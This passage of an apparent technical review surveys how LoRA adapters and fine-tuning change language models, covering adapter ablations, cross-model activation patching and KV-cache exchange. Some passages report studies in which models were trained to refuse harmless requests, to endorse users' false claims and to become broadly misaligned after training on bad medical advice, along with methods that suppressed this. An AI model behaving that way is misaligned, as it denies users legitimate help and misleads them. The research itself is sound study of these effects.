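But the same pattern in accuracy can appear without any redundancy. Suppose the right answer trails by 2 logits without adapters, and the adapters in each of the 12 layers raise its logit by 1, so that it leads by 10 in the full model. Removing one layer's adapters cuts the lead to 9 and leaves the answer correct, while removing all of them makes it wrong. Each layer contributes separately, and none compensates for the loss of another. Logit differences would distinguish this case from redundancy, but the experiment measured only accuracy.

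Removing the adapters also left in place the new layer-normalisation parameters and the task's classifier, which had learned to use adapted states. The classifier's failure without the adapters shows that it needs those states, but unadapted BERT may still contain the information for the task in another form.

Removing the adapters from layers 0 to 4 together barely affected performance on MNLI. This is better evidence that they are unnecessary than five separate removals would be, because with all five removed, none could compensate for the loss of another. Houlsby and colleagues concluded that training automatically concentrates the adapters' effect in the higher layers.

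### A rank-1 adapter for reasoning

A LoRA on every layer can hardly be smaller than the one in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*. The base model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the training data were 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Each of the 64 layers received a rank-1 module on its three MLP matrices and its four attention matrices, which makes 192 MLP modules and 256 attention modules. A rank-1 module adds (a · x) b, so its activation at each token is a single number, and 448 numbers describe the state of the whole adapter. The comparison is with a full fine-tune of the same base model:

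| Benchmark | Base model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 correct answers out of 30, so 16 correct answers instead of 15 would have raised the recovery from 73% to 82%.

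These results show that the adapter as a whole is sufficient for most of the gain, but not that any one of its 448 components is sufficient for any of it. The fully fine-tuned model doesn't contain the adapter and may reach its scores in another way.

The researchers switched off the adapter's components one at a time and used the KL divergence to measure how much the output distribution changed. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects. MLP modules had larger effects than attention modules, and the modules on the gate matrix, which controls how strongly each neuron responds, had the largest effect on average. The KL divergence reflects any change in the predictions, including changes of wording, so the modules with the largest effects may not be the ones that make the model better at mathematics.

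The researchers used benchmark scores to measure the effect of switching off whole groups of adapters. Without any attention adapters, the model did worse than with the full adapter but better than the base model. Without any MLP adapters, it did badly on all three benchmarks and scored below the base model on one.

With only two groups, removing one is the same as keeping the other, so each run is a test of both necessity and sufficiency:

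necessity of the MLP adapters + sufficiency of the attention adapters = 1

The MLP adapters are therefore sufficient for part of the gain. On the benchmark where the attention adapters alone scored below the base model, the sufficiency of the attention adapters is negative and the necessity of the MLP adapters is greater than 1. The two sets of adapters were trained together, so without the MLP adapters, the attention adapters may receive states that never occurred in training. The attention adapters probably don't add anything harmful to the model themselves.

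Nobody tested what a single component could do when attached alone to the base model. The closest experiment steered the model along the directions of individual components, and the results were inconclusive. Steering had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the usual strength, and the model then tended to write "Wait", a word reasoning models often use when they start to reconsider. An effect at that strength is weak evidence of what the component does at its normal strength. The inconclusive results also don't weaken the removal results, which concern necessity.

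An adapter on just one part of the network can behave much more like a steering vector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined what such an adapter adds at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For all the tasks shown, nearly every pair of the 40 added vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was adding more or less the same direction whatever the text. (A rank-1 module does this by construction, but one of higher rank need not.)

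The difference may come from how much of the training effect each direction produces. When the whole adapter is in one place, its single direction must produce all of it. In the reasoning adapter, each direction perhaps produces only a small fraction. Solving a problem step by step also requires different contributions at different tokens, which a constant vector cannot provide.

### Directions within a module

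Modules of higher rank raise the same question on a smaller scale, because some of a module's directions may matter much more than others. Before testing them, a researcher has to decide what the directions are. The columns of B look like obvious candidates, but for any invertible matrix M,

B A = (B M)(M⁻¹ A)

The module on the right computes exactly the same thing with different columns, so "the third column of B" has no fixed meaning.

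The singular value decomposition removes most of this freedom by writing the weight change as a sum of rank-1 terms with perpendicular directions, ordered by size. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) used gradients on a small set of examples to estimate how much the task depends on each term. They found that a few terms account for most of the effect and that many of the others are neutral or harmful. They also developed a way to improve a finished adapter by rescaling its terms without further training. As in attribution patching, the gradients give only estimates.

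Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, removed individual directions from a LoRA. They trained an ordinary LoRA for a while, converted the columns of each B matrix into perpendicular directions of length 1, froze those directions and went on training the remaining parameters. The conversion did not change accuracy on new examples in any of 14 cases. When they then removed single directions, a small number in the later layers had unusually large effects, mainly in the query and attention-output matrices and in the matrix that produces the MLP's output. Since training continued after the directions were frozen, the procedure may have caused some of this concentration, and an ordinary LoRA's effects might be spread more evenly across directions.

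*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) also provides some evidence about sufficiency. It compared a base model with two LoRA versions of it on a task about months. At layer 18, it replaced the base model's activation with each LoRA model's, but only along the directions in which the two differed most. With 16 directions, accuracy reached 65.5% for one LoRA and 68.9% for the other, while the LoRA models themselves scored 71.9% and 73.3%. Replacing random directions had no effect, leaving accuracy at about 37%.

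The paper describes this as recovering 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned performance, but this includes the 37% that the base model achieves without the patch. As a share of the improvement over the base model, the recovery is about 82% and 88%, which is still a lot for 16 directions. Because the patch copies activations that earlier modules helped to produce, it shows that most of the adapters' effect passes through those directions at layer 18, but not which modules produced that effect.

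### When blocks without adapters have the largest effect

Zuo and colleagues adapted only the query, key and value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, yet their main finding is that MLP blocks account for 58.4% of LoRA's effect. As explained earlier, unadapted MLP blocks can pass on a change that begins in the attention blocks. The figure has a further problem because it comes from ablating whole blocks in the adapted model.

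Suppose an MLP block contributes 5 to some score in the base model and 6 in the adapted one. Ablating the block removes all 6, although the adapter added only 1. The output-replacement experiment described earlier removes only that 1, because it restores the base model's contribution of 5.

The headline figure is almost the same as the 58.1% average of the reference measurements without LoRA, so it probably provides little evidence about the adapter.

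Zuo and colleagues report that output replacement gives a share 3.8 to 6.3 points above the reference, with margins of error that exclude zero. The reference can't come from the same intervention, because without an adapter a block's output is identical in both runs and replacing it would change nothing. It presumably comes from some form of ablation, so part of the gap may reflect the difference in method.

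Their comparison of the three adapted matrices is a cleaner test, because it switches off only the adapter on one matrix at a time and leaves the base weights alone. The value adapters accounted for about 46% of the summed effects and the query and key adapters for about 27% each, with similar results on all four datasets. These are shares of necessity, and they count interactions more than once. If the adapters change a query by δ and a key by ε, the attention score q · k changes by

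δ · k + q · ε + δ · ε

The last term disappears when either adapter is off, so it counts toward both effects. The value adapters are the most important of the three by this measure, but nobody tested how much they could do alone.

The score also ignores the direction of the change. It uses the absolute change in the probability of the model's most likely next token, so a module that lowers the probability of a bad answer counts as much as one that raises the probability of a good answer by the same amount.

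To see whether the same layers matter for different tasks, Zuo and colleagues listed the top 7 of the 24 layers for each dataset. The average overlap between two lists, measured as the number of layers on both divided by the number on either, was 39.5%. This means that two lists shared nearly four layers on average, while random lists would share about two. The first three layers were on every list. Outside those three, the lists shared less than one layer on average, about as many as expected by chance, and most of that overlap came from the English and Chinese versions of the same instruction dataset.

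They conclude that the important layers depend heavily on the task, but sampling error probably explains some of the disagreement between tasks. When they repeated a similar selection for this model with new samples of 30 prompts, the selections overlapped by only 65% on average, so we shouldn't expect 100% overlap between tasks even if the same layers mattered for all of them.

The early layers may rank highest in every list for the same reason that MLP blocks rank highest among components. The layer scores also come from interventions on whole blocks, and on a common set of prompts they correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with scores from the base model alone. Zuo and colleagues conclude from this agreement that the base model can be used to identify which layers are worth adapting. One would also expect the scores to agree if both mainly measured how badly the network breaks when a block is missing.

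### Choosing where to train

A ranking of layers could be useful for placing a new adapter even if it fails to explain a trained one. Zuo and colleagues zeroed each block of the unadapted Qwen2.5-1.5B, picked the 8 of its 28 layers with the largest effects, and trained a LoRA on those alone. In a single training run at rank 16, this LoRA averaged 59.1% on eight commonsense benchmarks, compared with 56.9% for a LoRA on all 28 layers. In three-run comparisons on other models, the average gain ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 points.

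This shows that 8 layers are enough for *training* an adapter that does well on these benchmarks. Testing whether the modules in those 8 layers are sufficient within the 28-layer adapter would require switching off the other 20 layers' modules and measuring performance without further training. The adapter could then perform much worse, because the remaining modules were trained to work with the ones switched off. When only 8 layers have modules, training can put everything the adapter learns into those layers.

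Whether adapting only some layers is sufficient also depends on the measure. On Chinese instructions, Zuo and colleagues compared ways of choosing 12 of 36 layers by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 12.32 with their selection, 14.06 with the first 12 layers, 15.00 with the last 12 and 16.42 with random layers. Adapting all 36 layers gave 5.75, so a third of the layers was far from sufficient here, although a similar share beat the full set on the commonsense benchmarks. Restricting the adapter may help mostly by limiting overfitting, as Zuo and colleagues suggest.

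Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose which layers of an adapter to give a higher rank by measuring how much fine-tuning had changed the connections between components. They fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B on five kinds of mathematics problem and scored every connection before and afterwards, using a refinement of attribution patching that averages the gradient over five points between the clean and corrupted activations. They then trained a new adapter with rank 32 in the five layers whose connections had changed most and rank 8 in the others.

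The adapter averaged 92.6% over the five tasks. The same adapter with its five high-rank layers chosen at random averaged 88.6%, and a uniform rank-16 LoRA, which has more parameters, averaged 89.2%. Most of the advantage came from two tasks. On one of them, continuing number sequences, the adapter scored 92.2% with the chosen layers and 81.7% with random ones. With higher ranks throughout (64 and 32), the average lead over random layers shrank from 4.0 points to 2.0.

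The random control makes this stronger evidence than a comparison with ordinary LoRA alone. But the connections that changed were concentrated in the middle of the network, and no control simply gave the middle layers more capacity. That might have worked as well and would have taken less compute, because the circuit method must fine-tune the model once before choosing the layers.

*From Behavior to Geometry* (Wang, He and Ling, 2026) studies whether LoRA creates new directions that separate a word's senses or only reshapes old ones. The task was to decide which sense of a word a sentence uses, such as whether a "bank" is a lender or a riverside. They found new directions, mainly in the middle layers and at the tokens that matter for the decision. With the same training budget, a LoRA with more of its capacity in those layers did better on both familiar and new kinds of text. It also used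 more varied ranks and a small correction to the answer tokens, so the improvement may not be due to the location alone.

The last of these methods restrains some layers instead of selecting others. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, ran causal tracing on Llama 2 7B and on models fine-tuned from it for mathematics, code and commonsense questions. They noised random tokens of the input, restored one layer's state at a time and added up the recovered probability over the whole correct answer. The largest effects were in the lower layers of the base model and moved to higher layers after fine-tuning. They took this to mean that general knowledge sits low in the network and task knowledge higher up, and proposed to penalise large changes in the lower layers:

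training loss = task loss + η Σ w_ℓ ‖D_ℓ‖²

Here D_ℓ is the adapter's change to the weights of layer ℓ, w_ℓ is that layer's share of the tracing effect in the base model, and η sets the overall strength of the penalty.

After commonsense training, an ordinary LoRA lowered the original Llama 7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 29.8% to 23.1%. With the penalty, the model kept 28.3% and also did better on one of the commonsense tests (65.6% against 61.3%). But guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so there was little knowledge to preserve. To save computation, Zhang, Xie and Zhang replaced the traced values of w_ℓ with a fixed curve, which is high in the first third of the layers, falls through the second and stays low in the last. The results support protecting the lower layers, but a researcher could have chosen that curve without causal tracing. This fits with Hase and colleagues' earlier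 finding that tracing poorly predicts where an edit will work.

### Do the studies agree on depth?

Most of these studies point to the middle or upper layers:

| Study | What the researchers did | Where the effects were largest |
|---|---|---|
| Houlsby and colleagues | Removed trained adapters and measured accuracy | Upper layers; layers 0–4 of 12 hardly mattered on MNLI |
| *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* | Switched off trained modules and measured KL divergence | Layers 44–46 and 62 of 64 |
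| Sato and colleagues | Removed single directions from trained modules | Later layers |
| Wang, He and Ling | Located new directions that separate word senses | Middle layers |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | Estimated changes in connections | Middle layers |
| Zhang, Xie and Zhang | Restored states in noised runs | Upper layers after fine-tuning |
| Zuo and colleagues | Intervened on whole blocks, adapted or not | Layers 0–2 of 24, plus others that varied by task |

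The seven results can't simply be tallied, because their measures are not comparable enough. Only the first three rows come from removing parts of a trained adapter. The others describe where information passes, how connections change, or how much the network depends on a block that the adapter may never have changed. That last difference alone could explain why Zuo and colleagues disagree with the rest, since zeroing an early block disturbs everything after it, whatever the adapter does.

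Removal tests may also overstate the importance of late layers. When an early module is removed, many later components can compensate, so the module could contribute a great deal and still look dispensable. A module near the end has few components after it that can compensate. Weight Patching instead identified early neurons, but it tests components by moving weights into the base model, which tends to favour early ones. The two kinds of test could therefore disagree about which layers matter, even for the same adapter.

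Experiments that train different layers also disagree about which depths matter most. Zhang, Xie and Zhang trained a LoRA on one layer of Llama 2 7B at a time and found that higher layers gave larger gains in mathematics and did less damage to general knowledge. In Zuo and colleagues' perplexity tests on Chinese instructions, the first layers gave better results than the last layers at every budget from 4 to 32 of the 36 layers. Learning to predict Chinese instructions may require changes to early processing that school mathematics does not. Depth made little difference in another experiment by Zuo and colleagues, where using the deepest 8 of Qwen2.5-0.5B's 24 layers instead of the 8 selected layers raised perplexity by only 2.2% on code and 4.4% on English instructions.

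## What happens when activations are exchanged between a base model and its fine-tuned version?

Cross-model patching copies activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Copying activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model tests whether they are sufficient for the fine-tuned behaviour, and copying them the other way tests whether the activations they replace are necessary for it. Switching off part of an adapter tests the weights that training added, while cross-model patching tests the activations those weights produce and also works for models trained without adapters.

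### Arithmetic training and the contents of boxes

Prakash and colleagues developed the method to explain why fine-tuning Llama-7B on arithmetic made it better at recalling which object is in which box. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q ...") and end with "Box F contains the", where the right answer is "apple". Llama-7B got 66% of these right, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven objects. Two versions fine-tuned only on arithmetic scored 82%. Goat-7B uses a LoRA, while the researchers trained all of FLoat-7B's weights on the same data. Vicuna-7B, which was fine-tuned on conversations, scored 67%.

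In Llama-7B, path patching identified 72 attention heads that matched the full model's accuracy when the researchers mean-ablated all the others. The heads form a chain. One group gathers information about each box's part of the list, a second detects the position of the correct object, and a third passes that position to the last token. The Value Fetcher heads then use it there to attend to the object and write it into the prediction. The same 72 heads reached 73% accuracy in Goat-7B and 72% in FLoat-7B, so arithmetic training kept and improved the chain.

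To find out which step had improved, the researchers copied the outputs of one group of attention heads at a time from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B. The outputs of the Value Fetcher heads alone raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. The outputs of the heads that pass on the position also raised it substantially.

The improvement therefore passes through the Value Fetcher heads, and the rest of Llama-7B can use their new outputs. But these heads act last and write the answer itself, like the neuron in the Nobel circuit, so copying their outputs also copies the effects of every earlier improvement. Fine-tuning may have changed these heads, or only the position signal they receive. Patching the heads that pass on the position also produced a gain, which suggests that at least part of the change occurred earlier in the model.

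Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism, but it also seems to have added heads to the circuit that do the same kinds of work. The circuits they found in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B have 175 heads each, roughly a superset of the original 72. On its own, the original circuit falls 9 or 10 points short of the fine-tuned models' accuracy.

### A preference in the middle layers

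Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, exchanged activations between Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version to study human preferences. The test used 80 prompts, each with one response that people had preferred and one they had rejected, and the score was the log probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Copying the tuned model's activations into the base model, one layer at a time, raised the score most in the middle layers, around layer 8 of 16. Copying the base model's activations into the tuned model changed the score little.

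The tuned model's middle-layer states were sufficient to shift the base model's preference but not necessary for the tuned model's own preference. Chaudhury reads this asymmetry as alignment information flowing in one direction, but the experimenter chose both directions of patching. If the tuned model's later layers can produce the preference from the base model's states, they also carry some of it, which counts against the title's claim.

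The small effects in the late layers are also puzzling. Only the normalisation and the unembedding remain after the last layer, so copying the whole state there should make the base model's predictions very close to the tuned model's. A much larger effect in the middle layers would mean that those patches overshot the tuned model's own preference, which suggests disruption at least as much as transfer. A recovery score would have shown whether the patches overshot.

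Chaudhury also supports the single-layer claim with a regression that predicts the patching gain from the distance between the two models' activations. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, but it was negative (−0.18), so larger distances predicted smaller gains. Patching only the four largest components of the tuned states gave nearly the same average as patching them fully (161.6 against 160.3). The paper gives those components' share of the variance as about 15% in one place and 0.986 in another. The study used one pair of small models and 80 prompts, so it only weakly supports any general claim about where preferences are located.

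### Exchanging the KV cache

Both studies copied activations at particular layers or heads. Loos and Eberle instead separated an adapter's effect on how the model processes earlier tokens from its effect on how the model chooses the next one. They isolated the first effect by exchanging the KV cache, the only route through which information from earlier tokens reaches later ones.

The experiments used LoRA adapters trained on 12 tasks for three instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Four tasks taught conventions: always answering in German, writing without capitals, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told to give only a number. Four taught dispositions. Three of those used bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice to produce misalignment on unrelated questions, and the fourth taught the model to endorse a user's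 false claims. Four taught capabilities: extracting shipping records as JSON, turning English requests into labelled trees, converting Georgian words into phonetic symbols, and doing the same for Hungarian words.

For each task, the researchers ran the base model with the fine-tuned model's key-value cache, and vice versa. In Qwen3.5, only one layer in four uses ordinary attention. The others keep a running summary of the text, which the researchers exchanged instead. They replaced the cache for all prompt tokens except the last, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and every generated token. In the third version, both models ran side by side. The receiving model picked each new token, and the other model supplied that token's keys and values for later tokens to attend to.

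Replacing more of the cache generally had a larger effect. The results fall into four groups:

| | Fine-tuned model loses the behaviour with the base cache | Fine-tuned model keeps it with the base cache |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model gains the behaviour from the fine-tuned cache** | The behaviour depends on how the model has processed earlier tokens: German, lowercase, refusal, misalignment, endorsing false claims | Either the cache or the adapted weights are enough: step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
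| **Base model does not gain it** | The cache and the adapted weights are both needed: misalignment on Qwen, if the last prompt token is left out | The adapted weights do the work during generation: JSON, labelled trees, phonetic symbols |

The top-left group means that the adapter matters mainly while the model reads the prompt. Loos and Eberle suggest that an engineer could switch the adapter off once the prompt is cached, and the base model would still mostly answer in German.

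Some tasks fit their group only roughly. Llama already reasoned step by step fairly often without the adapter, so that task's place in the table is less informative. With the fine-tuned cache, Qwen2.5 answered in lowercase only about 48% of the time. The phonetic tasks transferred partially. Performance on the JSON and tree tasks held up when the researchers replaced the prompt's cache but fell when they also replaced the generated tokens' cache. For the trees, part of that drop came from the endless repetition mentioned earlier, so it is poor evidence that the model stores the skill in the cache.

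Misalignment was rare even in the fine-tuned models, so the size of its transfer is easy to misjudge. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave seriously misaligned answers to 7.2% of open-ended questions, while the base model gave none. With its weights unchanged but using the fine-tuned model's full cache, the base model gave such answers 4.8% of the time, two thirds of the fine-tuned model's rate.

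### A few tokens carry most of the effect

To find the positions responsible, Loos and Eberle extended the exchanged cache one token at a time. They measured how far the receiving model's predictions had moved with

proximity = D_base / (D_base + D_fine-tuned)

where D_base and D_fine-tuned are the average KL divergences of its predictions from those of the two original models. The result is 0 when it predicts exactly as the base model does and 1 when it matches the fine-tuned one. If the divergences are 0.3 and 0.1, the proximity is 0.75. A patch that pushed the predictions equally far from both models would score 0.5, so a middling value need not mean that half the behaviour has transferred.

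On Qwen2.5, the proximity for German, lowercase and some other behaviours jumped at a few tokens of the system prompt (the fixed text that introduces the assistant), including the model's name and the comma after it. The user's question added little. The formatting tokens between the question and the answer added more, especially the last one, where the jump was large for dispositions. Qwen3.5 has no system prompt, and almost all of its shift for conventions and dispositions came from the formatting tokens just before the answer.

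The formatting tokens are identical in every training example, so training can change the model's activations at them in a way that is available whatever the user asks. This would help explain how training on medical examples can affect answers about other subjects. Loos and Eberle also cite work on ordinary chat training in which using the chat model's activations at the formatting tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else recovered much of the chat model's output distribution.

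### The same behaviour under different training

The classification depends on how the adapter was trained. Loos and Eberle repeated the German task on Qwen2.5 with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and with full fine-tuning. They replaced the cache for all prompt tokens except the last:

| Training | Base model answers in German with the fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model answers in German with the base cache |
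|---|---|---|
| LoRA, learning rate 0.00001 | 78–97% | about 0% |
| LoRA, 0.0001 | 78–97% | 64% |
| LoRA, 0.0002 | 78–97% | 86% |
| Full fine-tuning, 0.00002 | 72% | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning, 0.00003 | 21% | 97% |

The 78–97% is the range over all the LoRA learning rates. At the lowest rate, the fine-tuned cache was both sufficient and necessary. At higher rates it was still sufficient but no longer necessary. Under the strongest full fine-tuning it was mostly neither, although the fine-tuned model itself answered in German nearly every time. Full fine-tuning behaved much like LoRA at about eight times the learning rate. The adapter's rank made no difference to necessity at the lowest rate. At a rate of 0.00005, however, the share of German answers with the base cache was 10–17% at ranks up to 8 and 65% at rank 512.

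So "German is in the cache" describes the result of one way of training the behaviour, and training it differently can change where it is located. The JSON and tree tasks were more stable. Even at a learning rate of 0.0001, the fine-tuned caches never got the base model to do either task.

### Why one direction is not enough

Activation stitching exchanges all positions at one layer, whereas the cache study exchanged some positions at all layers. The researcher replaces the fine-tuned model's residual stream at layer ℓ with the base model's, for the prompt and every generated token, and the fine-tuned layers above then finish the computation. This gives the same result as a network with the base model's first ℓ layers and the fine-tuned model's remaining ones. For a LoRA, it is therefore the same as switching off every module in the first ℓ layers.

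If the behaviour disappears when the base model's first ℓ layers are followed by the fine-tuned model's later layers, training may have put the behaviour in the first ℓ layers. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, point out that the later layers may also contain much of the change but be unable to overcome the base model's states. To distinguish these explanations, we also need to test the opposite hybrid, with fine-tuned layers first and base layers after them. If that hybrid shows the behaviour, the early changes are sufficient as well as necessary.

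In the earlier two-module example, removing the early module u reduced the adapter's effect by 60%, although u alone supplied only 20% of it. The rest of the loss came from v's response to u.

Sharma and Trivedi found both patterns. For declining power and for answering questions truthfully, the two hybrids crossed the halfway mark within about three layers of each other, so the early layers that removed the behaviour when replaced were also nearly enough to install it. For agreement with the user's stated opinions, base states from the first quarter of the network reversed the fine-tuned behaviour in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B. But in the opposite hybrid, Llama 2 and Tülu did not reach the fine-tuned rate at any depth, and Mistral reached it only at layer 23. Refusal of harmful requests was also partly reversible in most of the models they tested.

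The method also suppressed the misalignment that follows training on bad medical advice. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 35.6% of answers to general questions were misaligned. Supplying the original model's states reduced this to 13.5% at layer 19 and 5.0% at layer 20. In the 7-billion-parameter version, random noise as large as the difference between the two models left the rate between 23% and 39%, close to the 35% measured without intervention, so the size of the change doesn't explain the reduction.

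The repair also undid much of the narrow training. With the layer-20 exchange, the 14-billion-parameter model's medical advice scored 58.3 out of 100 for quality, compared with 81.9 for the original model. In the opposite direction, misalignment appeared only when most of the layers were fine-tuned. The early changes are therefore necessary for misalignment but far from sufficient.

This is compatible with the cache results, where the base model became misaligned using all of its own layers, because the exchanged cache contains keys and values from every layer of the fine-tuned model, including the late ones. Another experiment fits this explanation. When Sharma and Trivedi replaced only the prompt's states in the 7-billion-parameter model, misalignment nearly vanished at layers 10 to 18 but returned when they made the exchange much deeper. A deep exchange leaves the fine-tuned keys and values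 of all earlier layers in place, and the generated tokens can still attend to them.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, put numbers on how much late changes depend on early ones. At the first token where a base model and its fine-tuned version disagree, Zhou measured how far the fine-tuned late layers raise the fine-tuned model's choice over the base model's. The measurement was made once with the base model's early layers underneath and once with the fine-tuned ones:

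| Fine-tuned models | Effect of the late layers on base states | Effect on fine-tuned states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on mathematics prompts | 3.43 logits | 3.28 logits | −0.15 |
| Five instruction-tuned models, average | 0.76 logits | 2.44 logits | 1.68 |

The last column repeats the four-point contrast. The late layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics, work equally well on states from a model without this training. In the instruction-tuned models, the late layers keep less than a third of their effect when given states from the base model. Scoring only points of disagreement probably exaggerates the contrast, because it was 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements.

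These models differ in many ways, so Zhou also trained pairs of LoRAs to give identical answers in one of four formats. One adapter in each pair learned to follow ordinary instructions, such as a request for JSON, and the other learned a made-up code for each format. In all six pairs of runs, the contrast was higher with the codes. The average increase was 4.18 logits for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.56 for Qwen3-4B. Perhaps the early layers had to learn to recognise the codes, while the base model could already interpret the instructions. Two of the three Llama adapters trained on codes still had a negative contrast, so using codes raised the contrast but did not consistently make it positive.

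### Does fine-tuning activate abilities or add them?

Many researchers believe that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model can already do. Chunting Zhou and colleagues stated the best-known version of this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in 2023. They proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format and style to use. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving through extensive further training, which would be strange if the model already had the ability.

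Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides use undefined terms. They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with access to the model's weights. Such a program might contain a prompt, some training examples or an adapter. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that short programs exist for many tasks that would need very long ones without access to the weights.

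No one can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks, which covered mathematics, translation and following instructions. By comparison, the rank-8 LoRA for a single matrix described at the start takes 131 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. With a model fresh from pretraining, reaching the best scores could take a program of megabytes or gigabytes. Both camps can find support in these results, since pretraining had already made the performance reachable and post-training shortened the program needed by several orders of magnitude.

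A short program can still add something new. In Loos and Eberle's JSON task, the field names, unit conversions and codes follow a house style that appears only in the training data. The tree task uses 117 intents and 77 labels that are also never in the prompt. All of this could fit in a few kilobytes, but the base model had no access to it. These tasks are evidence against any claim that fine-tuning *only* activates existing abilities.

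Conventions and dispositions support the activation view better. The base model wrote the German answers with its own weights after reading a cache that came from an English question. That cache seems unlikely to contain the German grammar and vocabulary for the whole answer. But Loos and Eberle's results can't show whether an ability came from pretraining or from earlier post-training, because all three of their base models had already been instruction-tuned.

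Cache transfer is also only an indirect test of whether fine-tuning added a new ability. German stopped transferring well under strong full fine-tuning, although Qwen2.5 could still write it, so a failed transfer doesn't show that an ability is new. Loos and Eberle cite work in which a frozen model matched fine-tuning on reasoning tasks after researchers optimised a cache directly, so a successful transfer doesn't always show that the model already had the ability. Their own result covers only what ordinary fine-tuning writes into the cache, which is less than a cache can hold.

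In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that several base models judged the truth of negated statements poorly, although probes could read the truth from their states almost perfectly. Post-training corrected the answers. When Laubrock exchanged states between the base and post-trained versions, the correction from the middle layers onwards came from the positions after the statement, where the model turns what it has read into an answer. At earlier layers, the states of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models traced. Probing alone can't detect this gap between having information and using it, and here training mostly closed the gap without having to add the information.

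The same kind of change made models worse at a second task, in which six model families had to say whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Probes separated the texts well, but post-training lowered the sensitivity of the models' answers by an average of 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and well-separated classes score 2 or more. Laubrock could trace the change by swapping layers in two models, and in both it came from weights in the early layers. So even where training leaves most of the information intact, it can affect more than the last steps.

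Studies of reasoning models have found something similar. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tries to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. It adds directions that trigger particular kinds of reasoning, and a classifier taken from the reasoning model selects when to apply each one. It concludes that the base model can already reason and that the reasoning model learns when to do so. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studied backtracking, where a model stops and reconsiders. A direction computed from the base model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack about as well as one computed from the reasoning model's own. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The reasoning model had learned a new response to a representation the base model already had, so it is hard to classify the change as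 either activating an existing ability or adding a new one.

Results on knowledge are also mixed. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that post-training leaves facts stored in the same places, but adapts many of the base model's representations of them and develops new ones. The direction for truthfulness was nearly the same before and after post-training and worked in both models.

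Fine-tuning can sharpen an existing representation without that change explaining much of the new skill. In the month task from *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Llama 3.1 8B answered questions such as which month comes four months after June. It was always right when the answer fell in the same year and mostly wrong otherwise, for an overall accuracy of 36.3%. The LoRA that roughly doubled this accuracy also sharpened circular patterns in the layer 18 states, which the base model already used to represent numbers. Copying only the sharpened patterns into the base model gave 37.3%, far less than the 16 most-changed directions had recovered, so the improvement depended on other changes the LoRA made at that layer.

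The mathematics model in Zhou's study is just as hard to fit into a simple split. Its late layers added more than three logits when they ran on ordinary activations from the base model, so the base model's early layers already supplied the information the late layers needed. The ability to use it was in the fine-tuned weights.

For many of Loos and Eberle's tasks, including all the conventions, a prompt that asks for the behaviour works about as well as fine-tuning. This is more direct evidence that the base model already had the ability than any exchange of activations could provide. A prompt could probably produce the right JSON too, but it would have to spell out the house style, which is the information the adapter added.
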